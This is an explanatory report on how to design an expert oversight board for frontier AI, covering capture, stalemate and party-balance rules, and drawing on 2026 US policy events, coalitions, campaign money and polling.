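# How to design an expert oversight board for frontier AI

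## What oversight boards are and the two ways they fail

An expert oversight board is a group of officials or specialists who together make decisions or give advice about the safety of a technology. Governments have long used such boards for nuclear reactors, medicines and stock markets. In 2026 the idea reached frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the few companies that build them). On 29 September President Donald Trump told reporters he was considering a ten-person board to police the safety of AI tools, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). He did not say who might be on it.

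Oversight boards fail in two ways. Some come to serve the companies they oversee, and others cannot reach a decision. If a country sets up a board for frontier AI, both risks will depend on who sits on it and who chooses them. The rules on seats, terms and votes also affect both risks, and a rule that reduces one often increases the other.

### Four forms

A commission is a government body led by several members who decide by vote. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors in the United States, has five members. In a single-headed agency, one official makes the decisions. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), for example, is led by a commissioner who answers to the Secretary of Health and Human Services.

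An advisory committee is a panel of outside experts whose votes inform an agency but do not bind it. The FDA convenes panels of physicians and statisticians before some of its harder decisions on drugs, but it can approve a drug that a panel has voted against. A self-regulatory organisation is a private body, funded by an industry and supervised by government, that writes and enforces rules for that industry. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) does this for American brokerage firms. The firms fund it, and the federal Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises it.

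A country can use more than one of these structures. The FDA combines a single head with advisory committees, and the SEC is a commission that oversees a self-regulatory organisation.

| | NRC | FDA | SEC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number at the top | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Term | 5 years | None fixed | 5 years |
| Party limit | At most 3 from one party | None | At most 3 from one party |
| Appointer | President | President | President |
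| Confirmation | Senate | Senate | Senate |

The last two rows are identical, so a party that holds both the White House and the Senate can choose the head of the FDA and a majority of either commission. The party-balance rule, which legally limits how many board members may belong to one political party, keeps that party from taking the remaining two seats but does not require the president to fill them. Fixed terms protect commissioners less than they once did because the Supreme Court in *Trump v. Slaughter* ended for-cause protection, the rule that a president could dismiss a member only for stated reasons such as neglect of duty.

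### Capture

The economist George Stigler set out the best-known version of capture theory in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that, as a rule, an industry acquires its regulation, and the regulation works mainly for the industry's benefit. Government can subsidize a firm, hold up its prices, hamper substitutes for its product and keep newcomers out, none of which the firm can do for itself. One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed any new trunk airline to start up since the board's creation in 1938. Firms tend to win contests over regulation because each has a lot at stake and will spend accordingly, while the cost to any one passenger or voter is too small to be worth a fight.

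Stigler's followers adopted his method as well as his theory. *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, edited by Carpenter and Moss (2014), describes him as holding that scholars should infer a regulation's original purpose from its effects. If a rule favours established firms, then presumably they wanted it and got it. Carpenter and Moss think this inference is far too hasty. Their example is an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer soon to become attorney general, advised a railroad president against seeking repeal of the law behind the Interstate Commerce Commission. Olney wrote that the commission's supervision was "almost entirely nominal" and that it would lean further towards the railroads' view as it aged. The letter shows that one interested observer predicted capture, though scholars have quoted it ever since as evidence that industry did capture even the earliest national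 regulators.

Their second example is more awkward for the theory because the facts are not in dispute. Once the large textile firms had complied with federal limits on cotton dust, they stopped asking for the limits to change. In 1992 the economist W. Kip Viscusi attributed this to self-interest, since the cost of compliance now kept competitors out. Carpenter and Moss answer that a rule may also remain unchanged because of inertia, broad public support, or the difficulty of getting any change past the filibuster, both chambers of Congress and the presidential veto. An unchanged rule is thus consistent with capture and with its near opposite, a political system too divided to act.

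Their definition of capture is stricter. New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* quotes it in full. The shift away from the public interest and towards the industry's must be consistent or repeated, and it must come about "by the intent and action of the industry itself". Anyone who alleges capture therefore has to state what the public interest required, show that regulation moved away from it more than once, and produce evidence that the industry intended the shift and worked for it. A single bad decision or a regulator's friendly manner towards the firms would not be enough.

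In the book's conclusion, Moss and Carpenter call capture strong when the regulation does the public net harm, and weak when it still benefits the public, but less than it could. They suspect that most regulatory systems are weakly captured and that strong capture is far less common. Abolishing a weakly captured regulator would be a mistake, since it still does more good than harm.

The vaguest term here is "the public interest". Carpenter suggested in ProMarket, an online magazine, that one can infer it from the statutes that Congress has passed and the courts have upheld, and then check whether policy has moved away from their intent in the industry's favor. That works tolerably well for drugs or reactors, but no federal statute yet regulates frontier AI. A law that created a board would therefore have to state the board's purpose fairly specifically, or nobody could later tell whether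 the industry had captured the board.

### Stalemate

A board is in stalemate when it can't make decisions because its members are divided or too many of its seats are empty. This can happen without any wrongdoing. Five honest commissioners can deadlock because their views about AI are irreconcilable, or the Senate can confirm new members so slowly that the board lacks a quorum, the minimum number of members who must take part for a decision to be valid.

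The political scientist George Tsebelis explained the underlying logic in *Veto Players* (2002). A veto player is a person or body whose consent is needed for a change. Each veto player will accept some changes and refuse others, so adding one may shrink the set of changes that can pass or leave it the same, but cannot enlarge it. Designers who fear capture add veto players to limit which changes can pass, but this can also leave the board unable to make decisions it could have made before.

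When officials must agree unanimously, adding more of them makes it harder for an industry to get a rule it wants but easier to block one it dislikes. Suppose an industry has a one-in-five chance of winning over each official, independently of the others, and that the officials it fails to win over vote against it. If *n* officials must all agree, the industry gets a rule it wants with probability 0.2ⁿ, because it has to win over every one of them, and blocks a rule it dislikes with probability 1 − 0.8ⁿ, because it needs only one.

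| Who decides | Industry passes a rule it wants | Industry blocks a rule it dislikes |
|---|---|---|
| One official | 20% | 20% |
| Three officials who must all agree | 0.8% | 48.8% |
| Five members, by majority | 5.8% | 5.8% |
| The same board with one seat empty | 2.7% | 18.1% |

When three people each hold a veto, the body is almost impossible to seize, but the chance that it is blocked is nearly one in two. The five-member board is harder to seize and harder to block than the single official, which is the best theoretical argument for a commission. That advantage depends on keeping every seat filled. If one seat is empty, two of the four remaining members can block a decision that needs three votes, and the chance of blocking triples.

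This calculation assumes that members act independently, which is its weak point. Members who share a party, a patron or a former employer are likely to act together, and if all five always did, the board would be no safer than a single official. The calculation also leaves out members who vote no from conviction, so it understates how often a divided board would stall.

Whether a deadlocked board hurts or helps the industry depends on the default outcome, meaning what happens to a product or rule if the board decides nothing. A company cannot sell a new drug in the United States until the FDA approves it, so a paralysed FDA would cost drug companies money, and they have reason to want it working. An AI company needs no federal approval to release a model. If a new board had to vote before it could stop a release, and could not agree, companies would be as free to release models as they were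 without it. They would have the kind of nominal supervision that Olney's railroads were content with, without having to capture the board.

Vetoes can still be useful. Established AI companies might some day want a board to act, for instance by imposing a licence that smaller rivals could not afford, and each extra veto would make that harder. Giving the decision to one official, or lowering the quorum so that two members can act for a board of five, can end a stalemate, but it also reduces the number of people an industry has to win over.

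### Oversight of frontier AI in the United States, December 2026

No federal law gives any board authority over frontier AI. The government has a testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, within the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). But *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* (Baird, 2026) points out that NIST builds consensus standards and is not a regulator. On 5 May the centre signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before and after release, sometimes with the safeguards reduced or removed, according to *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (Digital Policy Alert, 2026).

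On 2 June Trump signed an executive order that asks companies for early access to their models. Participation is voluntary, and the order gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026). The order allows 30 days for review, down from 90 in an earlier version. Politico described the cut as the industry's latest victory over heavier oversight (quoted in Semafor, *Trump signs AI order after delay*, 2026).

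By Stigler's reasoning, the shorter window would count as capture almost automatically. OpenAI's Greg Brockman and his wife also gave a combined $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump, The Straits Times reported. On Carpenter and Moss's test, the case for capture is plausible but unproven. The industry had pushed for lighter oversight and the change favored it, but someone would still have to show a repeated pattern and that 90 days would have served the public better than 30. The industry's intent is also not easy to judge, since by October the leaders of the major developers were themselves calling for a slowdown and for government regulation, as Baird notes.

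Another voluntary framework for government review of frontier models followed in August. Officials kept its rules private, which displeased smaller labs (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*). Such secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether the rules favour the large companies.

The most substantial arrangement so far is the White House accord of 29 September, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Trump signed it with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and xAI and with Brockman for OpenAI; reports from December list SpaceX in place of xAI. Microsoft, which had agreed to testing in May, did not sign. The text commits each company to four layers of control but sets no dates; *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (Free Press Journal, 2026) quotes it at length. The companies agreed on dates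 at a meeting with the administration on 3 December, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them.

| Commitment of 29 September | Deadline agreed on 3 December |
|---|---|
| Internal controls to monitor a model's capabilities and its alignment (whether it behaves as its designers intend) | Roadmap and timeline by 31 December 2026; minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
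| An internal team to check that the controls work | In place by 31 December 2026 |
| Assessment by an independent external auditor or evaluator | Auditor hired by 31 December 2026 |
| Oversight by an independent committee of the company's board of directors | Companies "aim" to hold a meeting on compliance by 31 January 2027 |

The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline, according to Stan. Each company hires its own auditor, and the board in the last row is the company's own. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but the White House announced no way to enforce it, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Londono (2026) of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, welcomed the accord in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* as a path towards a standard for self-regulation.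 The accord falls short of a self-regulatory organisation such as FINRA, which has one rulebook for all its members, can punish them, and is overseen by a federal commission. The signatories have promised to write their own standards and check their own compliance.

A task force called the Super Intelligence Force is responsible for the government's side of the accord. Trump announced it on 4 October, five days after he mentioned a ten-person board. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it, and Trump picked its four leaders. It adopted its charter on 15 October, starting a 120-day period, ending in mid-February 2027, to decide how the government should handle the technology. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the first meeting did not discuss new laws or rules, though the leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate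 late notice of incidents. One of the vice chairs is to build a system for reporting them.

The task force sought expertise from an advisory committee, the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology. It commissioned a report from the council on AI risk, covering cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability" (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*).

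Only Congress could create a permanent board by law. In September it was at an impasse, and the Republican House Speaker, Mike Johnson, called consensus "elusive", as Duball reported. A new Congress convenes in January 2027, after the elections of 3 November. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) describes one of the proposals already awaiting it, a plan for federal safety standards and testing. Trump still opposed federal legislation when he signed the accord. Unless he changes his mind, a bill to create a board would need two-thirds of both chambers to override his veto. If it fell short, the voluntary accord would remain in place.

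## Who has a stake in frontier AI and how the alliances shift

A constituency is a group that shares a stake in a technology and wants a say in how it is governed. Frontier AI has at least nine in the United States. Few have said what they want from an oversight board, so the table is partly inferred from their positions on testing, model releases and state laws.

| Constituency | What it would want from a board |
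|---|---|
| Frontier labs | Published criteria, firm deadlines and one national rulebook |
| Open-source developers | Freedom to release model weights (the trained numbers that let anyone run a model), at a compliance cost small firms can bear |
| Safety researchers | Compulsory tests before release and the power to stop one |
| National security agencies | Early access, classified testing and freedom to use the models themselves |
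| Labour | Attention to job losses and no override of state protections |
| Child-safety and family groups | Authority over chatbots that minors use, and a legal duty of care for the companies |
| Civil-rights and privacy groups | Limits on surveillance and discrimination, and no override of state laws |
| States | A federal minimum that they may exceed |
| Advocates of rapid development | Few powers, and an override of state laws |

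Several of these groups are divided internally, and groups that oppose each other on one question often agree on another. A dispute between the government and one company in June 2026 shifted the positions of several groups at once.

### The suspension of Anthropic's models

Soon after Trump signed his June order on voluntary review, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed compulsory third-party testing and a government power to block dangerous releases. Within two weeks the government had used other means to force two Anthropic models off the market.

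According to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026), the trouble started when Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, in Anthropic's Fable 5. Senior officials asked Amodei to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 voluntarily. He refused, arguing that a narrow jailbreak did not justify taking the models away from everyone.

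On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to order Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off worldwide within hours. Officials at first told WIRED that they would allow the models back only if Anthropic guaranteed that nobody could get around the safeguards on any of its frontier models, which security experts thought might be impossible. The officials settled for less, and on 26 June about 100 vetted companies, along with federal agencies and national laboratories, got Mythos 5 back. On 30 June the department lifted the controls entirely but reserved the right to reconsider. Meanwhile, at the White House's request, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of vetted customers for about two weeks.

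Five Democratic senators reviewed these events in a letter that Sen. Mark Warner's office published in *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026). They acknowledged that the security concern might have been real, but they objected to unpublished standards and private negotiations. They asked what notice, rebuttal and appeal a company could expect.

The episode complicates the case for a board. One department imposed the restriction within a day and lifted it in eighteen days, and a five-member commission would probably have been slower to do either. But the department had published no criteria, so outsiders could not judge whether it was right to impose the restriction or to lift it.

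The government was also a keen customer. Lau and colleagues note that in the same month, Trump told the military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster and to end contracts with vendors that repeatedly limit lawful government use. Many readers thought the instruction about contracts was aimed at Anthropic. A security agency with a seat on an oversight board would be judging products it wants to use.

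### Who wanted a regulator afterwards

The June controls drew similar criticism from people who had little else in common. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), warned that issuing ad hoc orders instead of setting clear standards could make America lose its lead and still let dangerous technology through. Dean Ball, the main author of Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025, who was by then about to join OpenAI, complained that the approval requirements were secret and changed constantly. Four House members from both parties demanded the legal basis for the controls.

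By July the heads of three rival labs had each published a plan for outside testing before release. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* compares them:

| Lab leader | Model for the regulator | Who would decide |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Federal Aviation Administration | A federal agency able to block a release from its first day |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | FINRA | An industry-funded body under federal supervision, starting with voluntary reviews |
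| Sam Altman, OpenAI | International Atomic Energy Agency | A US-led international forum that certifies companies and countries |

None of the three used an American commission such as the NRC as his model. Critics saw a risk of capture in these proposals because, unlike start-ups, the large labs already have the lawyers and security staff to get through certification.

The suspension cannot have persuaded Amodei to support a regulator, because he had already asked for one. It is more likely to have changed the administration's position. Axios reported that officials had publicly resisted an "FDA for AI" but, after improvising restrictions twice in one summer, privately admitted that a hands-off approach was untenable. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) recounts a Bloomberg report of 17 July that officials were considering an independent regulator modelled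 on FINRA. The software platform Hugging Face had disclosed a break-in the day before, but OpenAI did not admit that its models were responsible until four days after the report, so that incident can hardly explain the plan. The change in the administration did not go very deep. On 14 September Trump dismissed fears of an AI takeover as a "HOAX", and on 29 September he was talking about a ten-person safety board.

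### Divisions inside the industry

The labs' agreement on testing did not extend to open-weight models, which anyone can download. In July more than 20 companies, including Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, urged the administration to preserve access to them. Anthropic did not sign. Amodei opposed banning open-weight models outright but wanted compulsory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Also in July, more than 200 start-ups and investors formed the Little Tech Association. It opposed a ban on Chinese open models, which many small firms use because they are cheap, and pressed for stronger competition policy against the dominant platforms.

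State laws split the industry differently. Anthropic backed progressively stronger bills in New York, Illinois and Massachusetts, while OpenAI tried to align the states around a common baseline. Employees don't always agree with their employers' commercial interests either. More than 1,100 researchers and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI asked the government to support international work on tools that could slow automated AI development if necessary. If a board had a single seat for "industry", it would therefore be unclear which of these positions its holder should represent.

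### Allies across party lines, and the fight over state laws

In Congress, the most active partnerships pair a Republican with a Democrat. Senators Josh Hawley (Republican, Missouri) and Richard Blumenthal (Democrat, Connecticut) introduced a bill in September 2025 to create a federal programme to assess AI systems. A year later they pressed the leadership for a vote, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). In the House, Jay Obernolte (Republican, California) and Lori Trahan (Democrat, Massachusetts) lead the FRONTIER Act, which had three original sponsors from each party. Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran have a bill on shutting down models. Russell Fry and Suhas Subramanyam founded a caucus for small AI businesses, and Subramanyam also sponsors the FRONTIER Act.

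Republicans disagree with one another at least as sharply. Hawley believes industry-led evaluations are not enough. In the same week, Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana tried to pass a bill for a "kill switch" that companies would control, as Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Congress' AI safety window is closing*. House Speaker Mike Johnson warned against stifling innovation with burdensome rules.

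The hardest dispute is over preemption, the power of a federal law to override state ones. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Less than a year later Obernolte and Trahan put a three-year override of state laws on AI development into a draft bill. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that Carson called the override a "generational mistake" and that his group ran advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan, a fellow Democrat, to oppose a ban on state AI legislation. Labour groups also objected, according to Lau and colleagues. The privacy group EPIC has contested every federal attempt at an override since December 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

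By September, Senate negotiators had drafted a bill that would let Washington block unsafe models and would also override state laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Safety groups had treated these two measures as opposites.

On 16 September, twenty organisations and five individuals asked the Senate for binding safety standards set by the government rather than companies, compulsory independent audits, and a federal minimum that states could exceed, in a letter published by ARI (2026). The signatories included technical safety groups such as FAR.AI, consumer groups such as Consumer Reports, the children's media group Common Sense Media, the conservative Institute for Family Studies and the progressive Demand Progress Action. No AI company or trade union signed.

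This broad coalition agrees on only a few points. Its members oppose self-regulation and the loss of state laws, but the letter leaves open whether a commission, a single official or some other body should set the standards. It also describes further child-safety rules for chatbots as worth Congress's attention but does not include them in the minimum. Family groups and safety researchers who were allied in September could easily split once a board had to choose which cases to take first.

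### Campaign money

The AI industry is divided over regulation, and in the midterms its opposing sides backed two rival networks of super PACs. These committees may spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates. Leading the Future, launched in August 2025, supports light regulation and a single set of national rules. Its largest donors include the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, supports stronger safeguards. Each network has one arm for Democrats and another for Republicans, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

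*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) calculates that the networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries, including $21.3 million on one candidate, Alex Bores. Bores, a New York assemblyman, co-wrote the state's RAISE Act on frontier developers and later signed the September letter. Public First supported him and Leading the Future opposed him. He lost the Democratic primary to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so his loss was not clearly a defeat for AI safety policy.

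The networks then shifted their spending to safer races. Sledge found that by late October only 5% of their direct expenditure had gone to contested general-election races. One exception was South Carolina's Senate race, where groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on a Republican who lost. Most of the Republicans whom either network backed in the closest races also lost. Republicans did badly in general, so these losses are weak evidence about AI as a voting issue, but they suggest that money alone had not bought either network a dependable bloc in Congress.

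### What voters want

Voters are less divided than the organisations. In *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI*, Agsten and Bruine de Bruin (2026) found that majorities in both parties thought the government was doing too little. Navigator Research, a progressive polling project, asked a different question and got lower figures in *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The questions in the online poll *Trump and AI* (2026) were about priorities and the president.

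| Poll | Sample | Answer | All | Dem. | Ind. | Rep. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agsten and Bruine de Bruin | 2,980 Americans, October 2026 | Government does too little to regulate AI | 76% | 86% | 72% (with others) | 68% |
| Navigator Research | National survey, October 2026 | Wants more regulation of AI | 66% | 74% | 56% | 61% |
| *Trump and AI* | 1,007 likely voters, 15–16 September 2026 | Puts safety ahead of innovation | 76% | 80% | 77% | 73% |
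| *Trump and AI* | The same | Approves of Trump's handling of AI policy | 19% | 4% | 15% | 40% |

People who want more AI regulation don't necessarily want a particular kind of board. Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *Survey shows bipartisan support for federal AI safety regulations* that a July survey found support in both parties for a federal AI agency and government-designed tests. Navigator asked people to pick the three entities they would most trust to regulate AI. Independent experts outside government and industry came first with 48%, compared with 33% for a new federal agency similar to the FDA and 21% for AI companies. Independent experts are also the hardest choice to turn into an institution, because somebody has to select and pay them.

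AI is not yet a top concern for most people. Navigator found that the share who put it among their five priorities for the president and Congress rose from 7% in December 2025 to 21% in October 2026, but 61% chose inflation and the cost of living. People's opinions on issues they don't consider urgent can change when a party leader takes a side.

### Seats change more slowly than alliances

Suppose a board has five members with five-year terms, staggered so that one seat opens each year. A new alliance, say of Republicans and Democrats who favour compulsory testing, wins control of appointments but has no allies on the board. It gains a majority only when it fills the third seat, two to three years later, depending on how soon the first seat opens.

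A board with an odd number of seats *n* and terms of *T* years has an opening every *T*/*n* years. A president needs (*n* + 1)/2 openings to appoint a majority, so the longest wait for one is *T*(*n* + 1)/(2*n*) years. Cutting the terms on a five-member board from five years to three shortens that wait from three years to 1.8, but a president could then replace the whole board in one term.

An alliance that formed on 12 June 2026, the day of the suspension, would gain a majority on the board between June 2028 and June 2029. In the four months after that date, the administration shut down Anthropic's models, restored them, considered an industry-funded regulator, dismissed the danger as a hoax and signed a safety accord with the companies. At most one board seat would have changed hands in that time, and at most two would have changed hands in the sixteen months since Leading the Future began.

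Some of that delay is useful. A lab that briefly wins over the White House cannot gain control of the board in that time, and members chosen by different coalitions are less likely to vote as a bloc. But if the coalitions keep changing every year, each of the five members will have been chosen by a different one, and the board may struggle to find three votes for anything. The example also assumes that sitting members serve out their terms and do not change their minds. A president with the power to dismiss members could remove them early, and people who follow AI closely have often changed their views.

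### Party loyalty may yet absorb the issue

These alliances could prove temporary, because politicians and voters might come to divide over AI along party lines, as they have over other technical subjects. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) cites a September Politico poll in which 63% of Americans saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. Trump's voters in particular also gave priority to staying ahead of China and other countries, so voters who are equally afraid of AI can still disagree about slowing it down.

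Events in Congress offer some support for this view. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that AI safety talks between Republican Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar were at a standstill by late September. Democrats are set to hold both chambers from January, according to *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Klaassen, Klonick and Smith, 2026). If a Democratic Congress sends AI bills to a Republican president who opposes them, voters in each party would have a simple reason to take sides.

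The *Trump and AI* poll suggests that this sorting is about half done. Democrats and Republicans are only seven points apart on putting safety first. Among Democrats, 86% disapprove of Trump's handling of AI, almost as many as disapprove of him generally. Republicans' views on AI follow their views of him less closely: 77% approve of his performance as president, but only 40% approve of his AI policy and 42% are unsure. Neither party has a settled advantage on AI yet. In mid-September, voters trusted Republicans slightly more on the issue, according to Rothschild's *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (2026). A week later, a different pollster found a significant advantage for Democrats (Rasmussen Reports, *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats*).

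The unsure Republicans matter most because, if they adopt the president's position, party labels will start to predict how a board member votes on AI, and a rule that divides seats between the parties will balance the board on the main disagreement. In December 2026, such a rule would have counted Hawley and Kennedy as the same kind of member.

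## Seats divided by political party

At the NRC and the SEC, one party may hold at most three of the five seats. Congress has used this formula since at least 1882, when it set up a five-member commission to keep polygamists out of elections in Utah. *Partisan Balance With Bite* (Feinstein and Hemel, 2018) reports that more than half of all multi-member federal agencies now have some version of the rule. The reason for the earliest limits is unclear. When Congress added similar limits to the Federal Trade Commission and other new bodies under Woodrow Wilson, senators suggested that they would make agencies less partisan and more expert, but did not explain how.

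### What the limit requires

A Republican president who has put three Republicans on the SEC can fill the other two seats with independents or Libertarians instead of Democrats and still satisfy the rule.

There is little law on how to establish a member's party. The main guidance is a 2004 opinion from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch. It concerned the Commission on Civil Rights, which has eight members, at most four of them from one party. Two Republican members had changed their registration to independent, and President George W. Bush then appointed two more Republicans. As a result, six of the eight members were Republicans or had been until recently. The office concluded that only the other members' party at the time of the new appointment mattered, and that nobody needed to investigate whether their registration reflected their real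 allegiance. On that reading, an NRC commissioner from the president's party could make room for another member of that party by changing their own registration.

Feinstein and Hemel found no lawsuit to overturn a decision on the grounds that a commission had too many members of one party. They also found no president who had openly broken a party limit, and few who had evaded one by appointing sympathetic independents. Of 216 appointments to seats that a president could not give to his own party, only seven went to independents. Three of those seven were appointed by Democratic presidents but had been aides to Republican senators, so they were unlikely to be covert allies of the presidents who chose them.

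Presidents used to get round the rule more easily, by choosing members of the other party who agreed with them. Richard Nixon put James Quello in a Democratic seat on the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting and telecoms, after Quello gave $1,100 to Nixon's re-election campaign. A 1976 report for the Senate Commerce Committee concluded that presidents of both parties had avoided appointing "bona fide, honest-to-God" members of the other party.

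### Who picks the minority members

The Supreme Court has held that Congress may not give its own leaders the power to appoint commissioners. But the opposition's leader in the Senate usually sends the White House a name, and the White House accepts it or proposes another. Bob Dole did this under Bill Clinton, Tom Daschle and Harry Reid under George W. Bush, and Chuck Schumer in Trump's first term. The president can ignore the advice. Dole complained that Clinton was appointing "Clinton Republicans", and Reid accused Bush of rejecting several of his suggestions in the last year of Bush's presidency.

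The opposition gets most of its leverage by letting the president's nominee through in exchange for the nomination of someone it trusts. Devins and Lewis (2008), in *Not-So-Independent Agencies*, cite an estimate by the legal scholar Daniel Ho that the share of nominees confirmed in such pairs rose from 24% before 1980 to 48% afterwards. Ho counted confirmations as paired if they fell two days apart. This bargaining works only if the president wants the seats filled. Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Wall Street Regulators Set to Enter Rare GOP-Only Era* reported that the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, left the question of new Democratic members to the White House.

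### How far minority members differ from the president

Feinstein and Hemel studied whether presidents still appoint people like Quello. They collected the names of 722 people appointed to 23 agencies, including the NRC and the SEC, between 1979 and 2014. They estimated the views of 578 of them from their campaign contributions, using a database that places donors near each other if they give to similar candidates. The scale runs from −2 for the most liberal donors to 2 for the most conservative, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

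| President | Average score, own party's appointees | Average score, other appointees | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carter | −0.49 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Reagan | 0.80 | −0.01 | 0.80 |
| George H. W. Bush | 0.85 | −0.16 | 1.01 |
| Clinton | −0.88 | 0.75 | 1.62 |
| George W. Bush | 0.87 | −0.83 | 1.70 |
| Obama | −1.02 | 0.90 | 1.92 |

The Democrats Reagan appointed were, on average, centrists. Between 2000 and 2014, Democrats appointed by Republican presidents had almost the same ideology scores as Democrats appointed by Democratic presidents, and the same was true of Republicans.

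The party limit seems to cause this diversity, because Obama's appointees to other senior posts, where no limit applied, formed a single cluster near his own position. His appointees to party-balanced agencies formed two clusters, one around −1 and a slightly smaller one around +1.

Devins and Lewis attribute the widening gap to opposition senators, who learned to hold up nominations until the president chose one of their party's loyalists. Feinstein and Hemel think presidents ran out of like-minded candidates from the other party, since few qualified Republicans are liberal any more and few qualified Democrats are conservative. They tested the first explanation by checking whether minority members were further from the president when the opposition held more Senate seats. If anything, they were slightly closer. In November 2013 Senate Democrats abolished the filibuster for such nominees,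 so Obama no longer needed Republican votes to confirm a liberal Republican. The Republicans he appointed over the next year were still 0.18 points more conservative than those of the year before. The sample is small, as the data contain only 39 of his minority appointees over six years, but on the whole the shortage of candidates explains the timing better.

Contributions are evidence of opinions, but commissioners might still vote differently once in office. Ho's 2007 study of the FCC, *Congressional Agency Control*, therefore analysed roughly 100,000 votes cast by 46 commissioners between 1965 and 2006. His statistical model arranged the commissioners along a line according to who voted with whom, so he did not have to decide which rulings were liberal. A commissioner's party strongly predicted their votes, even after Ho took account of the appointing president's party. The most conservative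 commissioner was a Republican appointed by Clinton, and the three most liberal were Democrats appointed by Reagan and the two Bushes.

On ordinary left–right questions in American politics, the rule now works as its wording suggests. Whether it would also work on frontier AI depends on how well party affiliation predicts people's views of AI, and in 2026 it predicted them only weakly.

### Control of the majority, and party-line votes at the SEC

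Minority members can object, but the majority decides. Devins and Lewis studied twelve commissions from Warren Harding's presidency to George W. Bush's. When the White House changed parties, the new president needed 13 to 14 months on average to get a majority from his own party. Presidents took 26 months on average to appoint a majority of the members themselves.

A party limit shortens the time a new president may have to wait for a majority on the board. Feinstein and Hemel give the example of the SEC, where one term ends each June. Without the limit, Obama could have left Trump five Democrats in 2017, and Trump would have needed until June 2019 to replace three of them. With the limit, a president inherits at most three commissioners from the other party and can gain control when the first of their terms expires. The limit helps only alliances that follow party lines. Republicans and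 Democrats who jointly favoured compulsory testing of AI models could still have to wait up to three years for a majority, because the five-year terms are staggered.

Devins and Lewis also argue that once presidents have a majority, they get more obedience from it than they used to, because members of the same party now agree on more. They admit this part of their argument is more impressionistic than the rest.

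The SEC's recent history fits this pattern fairly well. The commission once passed most of its rules unanimously, but tension had been rising for a decade or so, according to InvestmentNews' *Has the SEC reached peak politicization?* Under Gary Gensler, a Democrat, the commission then advanced many new rules by 3–2 votes, the same outlet reported in *A legacy of wins built one vote at a time* (2023). Even fairly technical proposals, such as those on cybersecurity and outsourcing at investment advisers, were disputed. When Republicans took over, Democrats became the dissenters. In December 2025 the Democratic commissioner Caroline Crenshaw said her voice had become "one of ubiquitous dissent", in a speech excerpted in *Commissioner Crenshaw's Speech Highlights SEC's Partisan Divisions* (2025). She was alarmed at how quickly one commission would undo the work of the one before it.

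The FCC also became more partisan. Its votes once tended to be unanimous under chairs of both parties, according to the Technology Policy Institute's *The Partisan FCC*. Under Tom Wheeler, a Democrat appointed by Obama, the share of party-line votes on orders was higher than the average under chairs of either party since 1994.

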